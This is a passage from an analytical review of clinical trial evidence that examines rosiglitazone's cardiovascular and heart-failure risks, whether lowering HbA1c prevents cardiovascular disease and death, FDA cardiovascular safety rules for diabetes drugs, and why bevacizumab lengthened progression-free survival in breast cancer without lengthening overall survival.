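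Nissen and Wolski acknowledged most of these limitations and asked GSK to release individual patient records. Other analyses gave their finding some support. GSK had combined its own trials in 2006 and told regulators that the drug seemed to increase myocardial ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. Another meta-analysis in 2007, of only four trials with 14,291 patients, found a risk ratio of 1.42 for heart attacks (1.06 to 1.93), according to *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of the drug class. But it found no increase in cardiovascular deaths (risk ratio 0.90), and several of these analyses shared trials, so they aren't independent confirmation.

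### RECORD

RECORD was the outcome trial that European regulators had asked for. The investigators recruited 4,447 people with type 2 diabetes whose glucose was too high on one of the two standard types of pill, metformin or a sulfonylurea. They randomly assigned half to add rosiglitazone and half to take metformin and a sulfonylurea together. The main outcome was a hospital stay or death from any cardiovascular cause.

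The trial's aim was to show that rosiglitazone was not much worse than standard treatment, which statisticians call non-inferiority. The investigators decided beforehand that the upper end of the confidence interval for the hazard ratio had to be below 1.20, so the data had to rule out a 20 per cent increase in events.

After Nissen and Wolski published their analysis, the RECORD investigators released interim results they had not planned to release. After an average of 3.75 years, the hazard ratio for the main outcome was 1.08 (0.89 to 1.31), so the trial had not yet met its target of ruling out a 20 per cent increase. By the end of the trial, after 5.5 years, 321 people on rosiglitazone and 323 in the control group had had a main outcome event. Home, Pocock and colleagues (2009), in *Rosiglitazone evaluated for cardiovascular outcomes in oral agent combination therapy*, reported a hazard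 ratio of 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16), which met the target. There were 136 deaths on rosiglitazone and 157 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The trial is good evidence that rosiglitazone did not greatly increase cardiovascular illness as a whole, but weak evidence about heart attacks. The hazard ratio for heart attacks was 1.14, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.63, which includes both no effect and the 1.43 that Nissen and Wolski had found. The trial needed about 940 heart attacks to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent increase, but it had roughly 120. The patients were much healthier than the investigators had expected, and about 3 per cent of them had a main outcome event each year instead of 11 per cent.

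RECORD also had weaknesses that would tend to hide harm. Patients and doctors knew who was taking rosiglitazone. An independent committee judged possible heart attacks without knowing this, but only those that local doctors had reported. Doctors may also have treated the two groups differently. After five years, statin use was about 9 percentage points higher in the rosiglitazone group. Home and colleagues calculate that this could have lowered the hazard ratio by no more than 2 per cent, since statins reduce such events by about a quarter.

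Missing data is a bigger concern. At the end of the trial, the investigators didn't know whether 127 people were alive, and another 394 were alive but had stopped attending some visits. These 521 people made up almost 12 per cent of the patients, and there were more than four times as many of them as there were patients who had a heart attack.

Lost patients and sloppy follow-up make it harder to show that a drug works in most trials, but they can make it easier for a non-inferiority trial to succeed, because anything that makes the two groups look alike helps the drug. Many patients also stopped taking their assigned treatment. When Home and colleagues counted only the time patients spent on their two assigned drugs, the hazard ratio was 1.02 and its upper limit was 1.21, just above the target. That limit is only slightly higher than the 1.16 in the main analysis, but it means the trial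 did not succeed comfortably.

### Checking the trial again

In 2010, after an advisory committee had discussed these problems, the FDA required GSK to pay for an independent review of RECORD's deaths, heart attacks and strokes. *Methodology of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Lopes, Dickerson and colleagues, 2013) describes the review, which the Duke Clinical Research Institute carried out. A computer program searched the original database for possible events, and staff then read the paper records to find any it had missed. The program found 396 possible deaths and 2,052 possible heart attacks, and the staff found 31 more possible deaths and 49 more possible heart attacks. Doctors who did not know which treatment each patient had received then judged each case, using both the trial's definitions and newer ones from the FDA.

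The review could recover only information that still existed. The Duke team sent hospitals 70 requests for more details of possible heart attacks and strokes, and only 19 produced new information. A separate company traced missing patients, but this work added only 328 person-years of follow-up to a trial of about 25,000.

*Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) reported no significant difference in cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke, according to the Medical Letter's *Rosiglitazone (Avandia) Unbound* (2014). This answers the charge that the original committee had misjudged the events, but the main limitation remains that the patients had too few heart attacks.

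### Why the pooled results kept changing

*Rosiglitazone Revisited*, Nissen and Wolski's 2010 update of their analysis, covered 56 trials and 35,531 patients. The odds ratio for heart attacks fell to 1.28 but remained statistically significant. The earlier signal of increased cardiovascular death disappeared, with an odds ratio of 1.03.

Ten years later, Wallach and colleagues obtained the individual patient records that Nissen and Wolski had asked for, from 33 of GSK's trials. They could compare these records with GSK's summaries for 29 trials. The records showed more heart attacks than the summaries in 26 of those trials, and fewer cardiovascular deaths in five. Wallach and colleagues then added 103 trials for which they had only summaries.

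| Analysis | Heart attack | Cardiovascular death |
|---|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski 2007, 42 trials | 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98) | 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74) |
| RECORD, interim | 1.23 (0.81 to 1.86) | 0.80 (0.52 to 1.24) |
| RECORD, final | 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63) | 0.84 (0.59 to 1.18) |
| Nissen and Wolski 2010, 56 trials including RECORD | 1.28 (1.02 to 1.63) | 1.03 (0.78 to 1.36) |
| Wallach and colleagues, trials with patient records, without RECORD | 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51) | 1.15 (0.55 to 2.41) |
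| Wallach and colleagues, with summaries added | 1.09 (0.88 to 1.35) | 1.12 (0.72 to 1.74) |

(The RECORD figures are hazard ratios and the rest are odds ratios, which makes little difference for events this rare. The interim figures include events that the committee had not yet judged.)

Every estimate for heart attacks is above 1 and the confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the analyses disagree much less than the headlines suggested. The data fit a true increase of 10 to 20 per cent fairly well, but are also compatible with no increase. Cardiovascular deaths show no consistent pattern, and the trials with patient records included only 25 such deaths.

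Part of the variation comes from how statisticians handle trials with no events in one group. In such a trial, the odds ratio is zero or infinite, so many methods add half an event to each group. This creates a problem when the groups differ in size. Suppose a trial gives rosiglitazone to 300 people and a placebo to 100, and nobody has a heart attack. With half an event in each group, the odds ratio is

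$$\frac{0.5/300.5}{0.5/100.5} \approx 0.33.$$

The trial contains no evidence either way, but the calculation suggests that the drug prevents two thirds of heart attacks. Each trial like this has little weight, but of the 54 trials, 15 had no events in either group and 21 had events in only one. Making the correction proportional to the size of each group avoids the problem, and Wallach and colleagues mostly found slightly higher risks when they did this. From the same 280 heart attacks in the trials with patient records, they calculated an odds ratio of 1.30 (1.02 to 1.67) with Peto's method and 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51) with their preferred one. Peto's method needs no added events, but it can also be inaccurate when groups are very unequal, so neither figure is clearly right.

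The risk ratio also depends on how broadly researchers define a heart attack. In RECORD, Home and colleagues counted about 64 heart attacks on rosiglitazone and 56 in the control group. Wallach and colleagues searched the same trial's records, including later follow-up, for any mention of a heart attack and counted 167 and 158. The excess rose only from eight to nine, but the ratio fell from 1.14 to about 1.06. If some of the added cases were not heart attacks, or had nothing to do with the drug, they would appear about equally in both groups and make the ratio smaller.

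### What the regulators did

The FDA had warned about heart failure in 2001 and 2006. In July 2007, its advisers voted 20 to 3 that rosiglitazone also increased the risk of ischaemia, and the agency added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, to the top of the label. European regulators advised against using the drug in patients with narrowed coronary arteries.

On 23 September 2010, the two regulators responded differently to much the same evidence. The European Medicines Agency (2010) recommended taking rosiglitazone off the market because it had already excluded the patients at highest risk, and its committee could think of no further restriction that would make the drug safer. It offered to reconsider if GSK could identify a group of patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks. The FDA kept the drug on sale but soon limited it to a programme that supplied it only through certain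 mail-order pharmacies.

The FDA lifted most of these limits in November 2013, after the Duke review. "Our level of concern is considerably reduced", the agency said, according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013). It also said that RECORD did "not confirm the signal" of more heart attacks from the 2007 meta-analysis, which is true, but RECORD did not refute it either. The FDA (2015) later ended the rest of the programme. The drug stayed off the market in Europe, and few doctors in the United States still prescribed it when Wallach and colleagues wrote.

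A regulator can reasonably withdraw a drug without proof of harm when patients have good alternatives. The FDA can also reasonably allow a drug whose harm is small and uncertain. Regulators who make these different decisions disagree about who should bear the risk of being wrong.

### Heart failure and fractures

All the evidence shows a higher risk of heart failure with rosiglitazone, whereas the evidence on heart attacks is mixed. In RECORD, 61 people on rosiglitazone and 29 in the control group died of heart failure or went to hospital with it, a hazard ratio of 2.10 (1.35 to 3.27). That is one extra case for every 385 people who take the drug for a year. Wallach and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.54 (1.14 to 2.09) in the other trials with patient records, and at least 1.5 with every method they tried. They conclude that heart failure probably accounts for much of the overall cardiovascular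 risk they found.

In heart failure, the heart can't pump enough blood for the body's needs, and fluid builds up in the lungs and legs. Rosiglitazone seems to cause it mostly by making the body retain salt and water:

1. The drug activates PPAR-gamma in the kidney's collecting ducts, the last tubes through which urine passes.
2. The ducts return more sodium to the blood, and water follows it.
3. The volume of blood increases, so the heart has more to pump.
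4. A heart that was already weak may not cope.

The best evidence for the first step comes from mice. When researchers removed the PPAR-gamma gene from the collecting ducts alone, thiazolidinediones caused much less fluid retention, so the drugs must produce most of this effect through that receptor. Biologists still debate which sodium channel is responsible, and the drugs may also make small blood vessels leak. The extra fluid dilutes the blood, which probably explains much of the small fall in haemoglobin in patients on the drug.

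The fractures have a similar explanation. In RECORD, people on rosiglitazone were 57 per cent more likely to report a broken bone (risk ratio 1.57, 1.26 to 1.97). The increase was larger in women (1.82) than in men (1.23), and mainly in the arms, hands, lower legs and feet rather than the hips. Bone marrow contains stem cells that can become either fat cells or osteoblasts, the cells that build bone. Activating PPAR-gamma makes more of them become fat cells, which leaves fewer to build bone, and animal experiments suggest that it also increases the number of cells that break bone down.

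Pioglitazone activates the same receptor as rosiglitazone and also causes fluid retention, heart failure and fractures in women, which suggests that these harms come from activating the receptor and not from one drug. *The risk of heart failure*, a meta-analysis of studies of ordinary patients, found 16 per cent more heart failure with rosiglitazone than with pioglitazone (1.03 to 1.30), but a difference that small could easily reflect how doctors chose which patients got which drug.

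### How rosiglitazone might cause heart attacks

The proposed route with the most support goes through blood fats. According to its label, the full dose of rosiglitazone raises LDL cholesterol by 18.6 per cent compared with placebo. If a patient's LDL cholesterol starts at 3 mmol/L, that is an increase of about 0.56 mmol/L. Reversing the statin trials' rate of 21 per cent fewer events per 1 mmol/L gives

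$$\frac{1}{0.79^{0.56}} \approx 1.14,$$

or 14 per cent more major vascular events. This is close to the increase in heart attacks in the later analyses. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, though, because changes in LDL cholesterol take years to have their full effect and most of the trials lasted about six months. Nissen and Wolski themselves thought that the harm appeared too quickly, and was too large, for blood fats alone to explain it.

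The danger may also be smaller than the rise in LDL cholesterol suggests. Thiazolidinediones tend to make LDL particles larger, so each particle carries more cholesterol, and apolipoprotein B rises less than LDL cholesterol does. Rosiglitazone also raises HDL cholesterol, but the trials of CETP inhibitors give little reason to expect that to help.

Fluid retention could contribute more quickly. Extra blood volume stretches the wall of the heart's main pumping chamber, which then needs more oxygen. In a patient with narrowed coronary arteries, the extra demand might bring on a heart attack, and lower haemoglobin would add to the risk because the blood carries less oxygen. Nissen and Wolski offer this theory without direct evidence. It doesn't easily explain why pioglitazone, which also causes fluid retention, doesn't seem to cause heart attacks.

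The main evidence on pioglitazone comes from PROactive, a trial that compared the drug with placebo in 5,238 people with diabetes and a high risk of cardiovascular disease. The main outcome, a broad mixture of events in the heart, brain and legs, was 10 per cent less common on pioglitazone, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.095). Heart attacks, strokes and deaths together were 16 per cent less common (P = 0.027). This was not the trial's main outcome, so the result deserves less confidence than its P value suggests, but it would be surprising if pioglitazone caused many heart attacks.

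The two drugs also affect blood fats differently. Pioglitazone lowers triglycerides, but rosiglitazone doesn't. In a trial that compared them directly, the number of LDL particles rose on rosiglitazone and fell on pioglitazone. One reason may be that pioglitazone also weakly activates PPAR-alpha, a related receptor through which fibrates, an older class of drugs, lower triglycerides. But activating both receptors doesn't guarantee safety. Muraglitazar, an experimental diabetes drug that strongly activated both, increased heart attacks and other cardiovascular events in its early trials, and its developers abandoned it.

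PROactive and RECORD can't be compared directly. Patients in PROactive had more advanced disease, and their control group took a placebo. RECORD's control group took metformin and sulfonylureas, which may prevent some heart attacks, so a drug with no effect on the heart could look slightly harmful by comparison. Nissen and Wolski checked for this and found a similar increase in heart attacks in the placebo-controlled trials, though with even fewer events.

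### Does "off-target" fit?

An off-target effect doesn't explain the heart failure or fractures seen with rosiglitazone. The drug acts on the same receptor, PPAR-gamma, in fat, kidney and bone. In fat this lowers glucose, but in the kidney it causes salt retention, and in bone it reduces the supply of bone-building cells. The last two are on-target side effects, so a drug that bound only to PPAR-gamma would still have them. With torcetrapib, chemists could remove most of the effect on blood pressure and aldosterone and still block CETP.

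In Fleming and DeMets's scheme, heart failure and fractures are type D harms, which a drug causes outside the disease process. A person without diabetes who took rosiglitazone would also retain fluid. HbA1c doesn't reflect these harms because it measures only glucose. In RECORD, HbA1c was lower after five years on rosiglitazone than on the standard drugs.

Whether any heart attacks caused by rosiglitazone are on-target or off-target effects depends on the mechanism, which nobody has established. If extra fluid causes them, they are on-target. If blood fats cause them, the answer depends on why rosiglitazone and pioglitazone affect blood fats differently. Perhaps activating PPAR-gamma is mildly bad for blood fats, and pioglitazone offsets this by also activating PPAR-alpha. In that case rosiglitazone's harm would be on-target, and pioglitazone would have a helpful off-target effect.

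Another possibility is that the two drugs fit into PPAR-gamma differently and switch on different sets of genes, as Nissen and Wolski report that even closely related drugs of this type do. The harm would then be on-target, because it comes through PPAR-gamma, but specific to rosiglitazone. Comparing drugs that share a target cannot detect such a harm, because the comparison relies on both drugs affecting the target in the same way. If this explanation is right, chemists might one day separate the benefit from some of the harms by finding a molecule that switches on the glucose-lowering genes and few of the others.

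## Does lowering HbA1c itself prevent heart disease and death?

To separate the effect of lower glucose from the side effects of any one drug, researchers ran trials that compared strict glucose control with looser control, using whichever drugs each patient needed. Strict control usually reduced damage to the small blood vessels of the eyes, kidneys and nerves. It reduced heart attacks and strokes slightly, but it did not reduce deaths within a few years in people who had had diabetes for a long time. HbA1c is therefore a fairly good surrogate for small-vessel damage but a poor one for heart attacks, strokes and death.

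### Eyes, kidneys and nerves

High glucose gradually damages the smallest blood vessels. The clearest evidence that lowering it helps comes from the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial of 1,441 people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make almost no insulin. HbA1c averaged about 7 per cent under strict glucose control and 9 per cent under usual care, according to *Glycemia and Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*. After more than six years, strict control had reduced eye, nerve and kidney damage by roughly 40 to 60 per cent, depending on the kind.

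The results in type 2 diabetes are similar but weaker. In the ADVANCE trial, strict control reduced small-vessel events by 14 per cent, mostly by preventing kidney disease (*The Legacy Effect in the Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease*). In the ACCORD trial, it slowed some early signs of damage but did not reduce advanced small-vessel disease (*Association Between Obesity and Microvascular Diseases in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*). Many of the events in these trials are measurements, such as changes in photographs of the retina or protein in the urine, so the evidence that lower HbA1c prevents blindness and kidney failure is weaker than the evidence that it prevents their early signs.

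### Four trials of strict control

People with higher HbA1c also have more heart disease. Each additional percentage point goes with about 18 per cent more cardiovascular events and 12 to 14 per cent more deaths, according to Gerstein, Miller and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes*, the main report of ACCORD. Four large trials tested whether lowering HbA1c would reverse this. The HbA1c figures below come from *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes*, and the hazard ratios compare strict with looser control. (For UKPDS, the ratios are relative risks, and the events are heart attacks only.)

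| | UKPDS | ACCORD | ADVANCE | VADT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 3,867 | 10,251 | 11,140 | 1,791 |
| Years with diabetes at entry | newly diagnosed | 10 | 8 | 11.5 |
| HbA1c, strict and looser control | 7.0% and 7.9% | 6.4% and 7.5% | 6.4% and 7.0% | 6.9% and 8.4% |
| Major cardiovascular events | 0.84 (0.71 to 1.00) | 0.90 (0.78 to 1.04) | 0.94 (0.84 to 1.06) | 0.88 (0.74 to 1.05) |
| Deaths from any cause | 0.94 (0.80 to 1.10) | 1.22 (1.01 to 1.46) | 0.93 (0.83 to 1.06) | 1.07 (0.81 to 1.42) |

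No single trial clearly showed a reduction in cardiovascular events, but all four estimates are below 1. The average hazard ratio across ACCORD, ADVANCE and VADT, weighted by precision, is 0.91 (0.84 to 0.99). The correlation predicts about 0.86 for the average difference in HbA1c, so the trials are compatible with most of the expected benefit. For deaths, the same average is 1.02 (0.92 to 1.12), and the prediction of about 0.90 is just outside the interval.

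The UK Prospective Diabetes Study (UKPDS) suggests that a benefit may take much longer to appear. The investigators kept following the patients after the trial ended, and the two groups' HbA1c soon became similar. *Post-trial monitoring of a randomised controlled trial of intensive glycaemic control* (2024) reports that, up to 24 years after the trial, patients who had started on strict control with a sulfonylurea or insulin had 10 per cent fewer deaths (2 to 17), 17 per cent fewer heart attacks (6 to 26) and 26 per cent less small-vessel disease (14 to 36). Perhaps early control prevents damage that is hard to reverse later. That would also explain why ADVANCE found no long-term benefit from strict control, since its patients had already had diabetes for eight years on average.

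UKPDS also gives reason for caution about HbA1c as a surrogate. Some overweight patients received metformin, and their death rate during the trial was 36 per cent lower than that of patients on diet alone. Strict control with the other drugs reduced deaths much less. The review *Metformin* takes this difference as evidence that metformin helps in ways other than lowering glucose. Even after the longest follow-up, metformin had not significantly reduced small-vessel disease, the outcome that HbA1c predicts best. But only 342 patients received metformin in that comparison, and in another part of the trial, patients who added metformin to a sulfonylurea died more often.

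### Why did more patients die in ACCORD?

The ACCORD trial tested strict treatment, aiming for an HbA1c below 6 per cent, in people at high risk of heart disease. Investigators stopped the strict treatment after an average of 3.5 years. By then 257 patients on it had died, compared with 203 on standard treatment, or one extra death for every 95 people treated. Yet strict treatment reduced non-fatal heart attacks by 24 per cent (hazard ratio 0.76, confidence interval 0.62 to 0.92). Researchers have proposed several explanations for the extra deaths.

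Hypoglycaemia, in which glucose falls too low, is the most obvious explanation for the extra deaths under strict control. It can cause seizures and disturb the heart's rhythm, and severe episodes were three times as common under strict control. A recent review, *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk*, still links the extra deaths to it. Bonds, Miller and colleagues (2010), in *The association between symptomatic, severe hypoglycaemia and mortality in type 2 diabetes*, found that patients who had had a severe episode were more likely to die. After adjustment for other differences between patients, the hazard ratio was 1.41 under strict control and 2.30 under standard control.

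If the whole association between severe hypoglycaemia and death is causal, hypoglycaemia would account for about 15 of the 53 deaths after a severe episode in the strict group (53 × 0.41/1.41) and about 12 of the 21 in the standard group (21 × 1.30/2.30). It would therefore explain only three or four of the 57 extra deaths in this analysis. The main weakness of this rough estimate is that someone who dies alone during a first episode may leave no record of it.

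Weight gain is a weaker explanation for the extra deaths in ACCORD. Patients under strict control gained 3.5 kg in three years, compared with 0.4 kg in the other group. But *Cardiovascular disease and glycemic control in type 2 diabetes* reports a larger difference in VADT, 8.2 kg compared with 4.1 kg, and VADT found no clear increase in deaths.

Particular drugs might be responsible for the extra deaths. About nine in ten patients under strict control took rosiglitazone at some point, compared with nearly six in ten in the standard group. But even if rosiglitazone raised the risk of death by 20 per cent, which is more than later analyses found, the extra third of patients taking it would raise the group's deaths by only about 7 per cent. If rosiglitazone were the cause, one would also expect more heart attacks under strict control, but there were fewer. *Insulin Dose and Cardiovascular Mortality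 in the ACCORD Trial* (2015) found no association between insulin dose and cardiovascular death after adjusting for patients' health at entry. Drug combinations are harder to rule out, because 42 per cent of patients in the strict group took three or more classes of pill, compared with 19 per cent in the standard group.

The low HbA1c itself may not have been the problem either. *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality* (Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues, 2010) linked the extra deaths to patients whose HbA1c stayed above 7 per cent despite strict treatment. Doctors' repeated attempts to lower it may have harmed these patients, or they may have been sicker to begin with. The comparison was not randomised, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

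Chance may well have contributed to the extra deaths in ACCORD. The confidence interval only just excludes 1, and stopping early may have exaggerated the harm, as in ILLUMINATE. ADVANCE reached the same HbA1c without extra deaths. If strict control had the same effect on deaths in ACCORD, ADVANCE and VADT, their results would differ this much by chance about one time in twenty. It remains plausible that lowering glucose in certain ways or in certain patients does cause harm, but nobody has identified which ways or which patients.

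### The FDA's cardiovascular safety rule

The FDA used to approve diabetes drugs on small, short trials. It generally wanted 300 to 600 patients to have taken a drug for six months and only 100 for a year, according to slides from the Duke Clinical Research Institute (2020). The agency changed its approach after the 2007 analysis of rosiglitazone, as Mezher (2020) recounts in *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs*.

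The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) kept HbA1c as an acceptable main endpoint, because lowering it relieves the symptoms of high glucose and should reduce small-vessel disease. But the FDA also asked companies to show that a new drug did not raise cardiovascular risk too much. Before approval, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

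The number of events a company needs depends on the limit. If a drug has no effect on cardiovascular risk and the groups are equal in size, a 90 per cent chance of meeting a limit $U$ requires about

$$\frac{4\,(1.96+1.28)^2}{(\ln U)^2}$$

events. This is about 122 events for 1.8 and 610 for 1.3. Companies therefore had to recruit older, sicker patients, whom earlier trials had often excluded, and follow them for years.

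Rosiglitazone might have passed under the rule. RECORD's final result would have met the 1.3 limit, although its main outcome was broader than the one the FDA specified. The FDA also did not require companies to count heart failure, rosiglitazone's clearest harm to the heart.

By 2018, many of the trials had finished, and the FDA's advisers voted 10 to 9 to keep requiring them, according to MDedge. The FDA's draft *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) withdrew the 2008 guidance, noting that none of the trials had found an increase in heart attacks or other ischaemic events and that some had found a reduction. Instead of the fixed limits, it proposed at least 4,000 patient-years on the drug in phase 3, including 600 patients with cardiovascular disease, and further trials only if the early data suggested a problem.

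This is much cheaper, but it would miss harms that trials under the old rule could detect. If 1 patient in 100 has a major cardiovascular event each year, 4,000 patient-years on the drug and 4,000 in the control group would produce about 80 events. That is too few for a good chance of ruling out even an 80 per cent increase in risk.

### Drugs that did better or worse than their HbA1c

The rule's most important result was one it was not designed to find. Some drugs saved lives, and their small effects on HbA1c can't explain why. These are three of the placebo-controlled trials:

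| | Empagliflozin (EMPA-REG OUTCOME, 2015) | Liraglutide (LEADER, 2016) | Saxagliptin (SAVOR-TIMI 53, 2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 7,020 | 9,340 | 16,492 |
| Difference in HbA1c, percentage points | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Major cardiovascular events | 0.86 (0.74 to 0.99) | 0.87 (0.78 to 0.97) | 1.00 (0.89 to 1.12) |
| Cardiovascular deaths | 0.62 (0.49 to 0.77) | 0.78 (0.66 to 0.93) | 1.03 (0.87 to 1.22) |
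| Hospital stays for heart failure | 0.65 (0.50 to 0.85) | 0.87 (0.73 to 1.05) | 1.27 (1.07 to 1.51) |

Going by the correlation, lowering HbA1c by half a point should reduce deaths by about 6 per cent, but empagliflozin reduced cardiovascular deaths by 38 per cent. It blocks SGLT2, a protein that returns glucose and sodium from the kidney's tubes to the blood, so patients lose sugar, salt and water in their urine. Rosiglitazone makes patients retain salt and water and raises their risk of heart failure, which empagliflozin lowers. Researchers still debate how much of empagliflozin's benefit comes from losing fluid and how much from other effects on the heart and kidneys. The sugar in the urine also encourages genital yeast infections, so blocking SGLT2 both helps and harms patients in ways that HbA1c does not measure.

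DAPA-HF (2019) provides the strongest evidence that the benefit does not depend on glucose. It tested dapagliflozin, another SGLT2 inhibitor, in 4,744 people with heart failure, more than half of whom did not have diabetes. The drug reduced cardiovascular deaths and worsening heart failure by 26 per cent and worked about as well in people without diabetes, whose HbA1c it hardly changed.

Liraglutide imitates GLP-1, a gut hormone that triggers insulin release when glucose is high and reduces appetite. Liraglutide's 13 per cent reduction in major events is less surprising, because a reduction of 6 or 7 per cent would fit the correlation and is within the confidence interval. But a related drug, semaglutide, reduced major events by 20 per cent (10 to 28) in the SELECT trial (2023), whose 17,604 patients had cardiovascular disease and were overweight but did not have diabetes. Weight loss may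 explain part of that reduction.

In SURPASS-CVOT (2025), more than 13,000 people with type 2 diabetes took either tirzepatide, which acts on the GLP-1 receptor and a second hormone receptor, or dulaglutide, an older GLP-1 drug. Tirzepatide lowered HbA1c by about 0.8 percentage points more and also reduced weight more, but the difference in major cardiovascular events could have been due to chance (hazard ratio 0.92, confidence interval 0.83 to 1.01). The correlation would predict a hazard ratio of 0.87, which is also within the interval, so the trial doesn't settle whether the extra fall in glucose helped.

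Saxagliptin blocks an enzyme that breaks down the body's own GLP-1. It easily passed the FDA's test, but over about two years one extra patient in every 140 taking it went to hospital with heart failure. Sitagliptin, which blocks the same enzyme, did not increase heart failure in its own large trial. The harm may therefore be specific to saxagliptin, though nobody has established its cause.

### Does a larger fall in HbA1c predict fewer deaths?

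If HbA1c were a good surrogate for death across diabetes drugs, the drugs that lower it most should prevent the most deaths. *Is HbA1c a valid surrogate for mortality in type 2 diabetes?* (Baechle, Scherler and colleagues, 2022) compared effects on HbA1c with effects on death in 205 randomised trials and concluded that HbA1c is not a valid surrogate for death.

There is too little data to support such a firm conclusion. Half the comparisons lasted 26 weeks or less, and there were only 361 deaths across 346 comparisons, or about one each. The analysis estimated that a one-point fall in HbA1c is associated with 12 per cent fewer deaths, almost exactly what the correlation among patients predicts, but the interval runs from 26 per cent fewer to 4 per cent more. Baechle and colleagues also required the effects on HbA1c and on deaths to correlate perfectly, which is impossible when most of the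 differences in deaths are due to chance. Their analysis shows that short trials of glucose-lowering drugs provide very little evidence about survival, which is reason enough not to rely on HbA1c to predict it.

They also cite an analysis that reached the opposite result. Across the large cardiovascular trials, drugs that lowered HbA1c more also prevented more major cardiovascular events (correlation 0.88, 0.67 to 0.96), even after adjustment for weight loss. Baechle and colleagues object that patients in the control groups could add other glucose-lowering drugs, which shrinks the difference in HbA1c between the groups and makes it hard to interpret. The trials also tested only a few classes of drug. GLP-1 drugs tend to lower HbA1c more than saxagliptin and related drugs do, and they also prevent more heart attacks and strokes, so the correlation could reflect differences between the classes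 other than their effect on glucose.

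## Why did bevacizumab slow breast cancer without lengthening life?

Bevacizumab lengthened PFS in most of its breast cancer trials, but none showed a significant gain in overall survival (OS). This is most likely because the drug usually delayed tumour growth by only one to three months. Women lived for more than a year after their tumours grew, and their survival varied far too much for a trial of a few hundred women to detect such a small gain. Bevacizumab also seriously harmed some women, mostly by blocking the molecule it was designed to block, but it probably killed too few of them to cancel a large benefit.

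### How blocking VEGF slows a tumour

A small clump of cancer cells can live on oxygen that seeps in from nearby blood vessels, but a growing tumour soon needs vessels of its own. Cells that run short of oxygen release vascular endothelial growth factor (VEGF), a protein that attaches to receptors on the endothelial cells lining nearby vessels. The endothelial cells then divide and form new branches towards the tumour.

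Bevacizumab, which Genentech sells as Avastin, is an antibody that binds selectively to VEGF in the circulation, according to *Targeting Angiogenesis in Breast Cancer*. Bound VEGF can't activate its receptors, so fewer new blood vessels form and the tumour grows more slowly. The drug does little to the cancer cells themselves, so doctors usually give it with chemotherapy. Its effect tends to wear off, partly because tumours can get blood in other ways, such as releasing different growth signals or growing along existing vessels.

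### The four breast cancer trials

Metastatic breast cancer, which has spread to other parts of the body, is almost always incurable, and treatment aims to prolong life and relieve symptoms. Half of patients die within about 18 to 24 months, according to *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication* (Pazdur, 2010), a memo by the head of the FDA's cancer drug office.

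In four trials, investigators randomly assigned women with metastatic disease to chemotherapy with or without bevacizumab. Women in AVF2119g had already taken two standard kinds of chemotherapy, while those in the other trials had not had any for metastatic disease. The figures below come from *Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits* (Vitry, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015). The AVADO results are for the higher of its two bevacizumab doses.

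| Trial | Women | Chemotherapy | Gain in median PFS | Hazard ratio, PFS | Hazard ratio, OS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVF2119g | 462 | Capecitabine | 0.7 months | 0.98 (0.77 to 1.25) | 1.05 (0.86 to 1.30) |
| E2100 | 722 | Paclitaxel | 5.5 months | 0.48 (0.39 to 0.61) | 0.87 (0.72 to 1.05) |
| AVADO | 736 | Docetaxel | 0.9 months | 0.62 (0.48 to 0.79) | 1.00 (0.76 to 1.32) |
| RIBBON-1 | 622 | A taxane or an anthracycline | 1.2 months | 0.64 (0.52 to 0.80) | 1.11 (0.86 to 1.43) |
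| RIBBON-1 | 615 | Capecitabine | 2.9 months | 0.69 (0.56 to 0.84) | 0.88 (0.69 to 1.13) |

AVF2119g was an early warning against judging bevacizumab by tumour size. The drug raised the share of women whose tumours shrank from 9.1 to 19.8 per cent, but lengthened neither progression-free nor overall survival.

The FDA approved bevacizumab for breast cancer based on E2100, but no later trial of the drug with chemotherapy came close to E2100's 5.5-month gain in progression-free survival. Pazdur suggests that chance inflated the result because the investigators stopped the trial early, after 357 of the planned 546 progressions or deaths.

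Genentech argued that bevacizumab works especially well with paclitaxel, the chemotherapy used in E2100. After the FDA revoked the drug's breast cancer approval, the company planned another trial of the pair, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA commissioner's hammer falls on Avastin; breast cancer use revoked* (2011). In MERiDiAN, a later trial of the same combination, median progression-free survival was 11.0 months with bevacizumab and 8.8 months without it, according to *Antiangiogenic therapy in breast cancer*. That gain of 2.2 months is well within the range of the other trials, so paclitaxel is unlikely to explain the larger gain in E2100.

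The trials' hazard ratios differ less than their gains in median progression-free survival. AVADO's ratio of 0.62 implies a sizeable effect, although the median rose by less than a month. The median marks only the point at which half the patients have progressed or died, while the hazard ratio averages over the whole trial, so a drug that mainly helps patients who progress late can improve the hazard ratio with little change in the median. According to CancerNetwork, David Miles, who led AVADO, told reporters that the hazard ratio was "the more important measure" for this reason. He has a point, but a patient can't learn from a hazard ratio how much time she is likely to gain.

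Bevacizumab can also add more months of PFS when the cancer progresses more slowly. Two trials that added it to hormone treatment found gains in median PFS of 4.6 and 4.9 months. Only the 4.6-month gain was statistically significant, and neither trial found a difference in overall survival.

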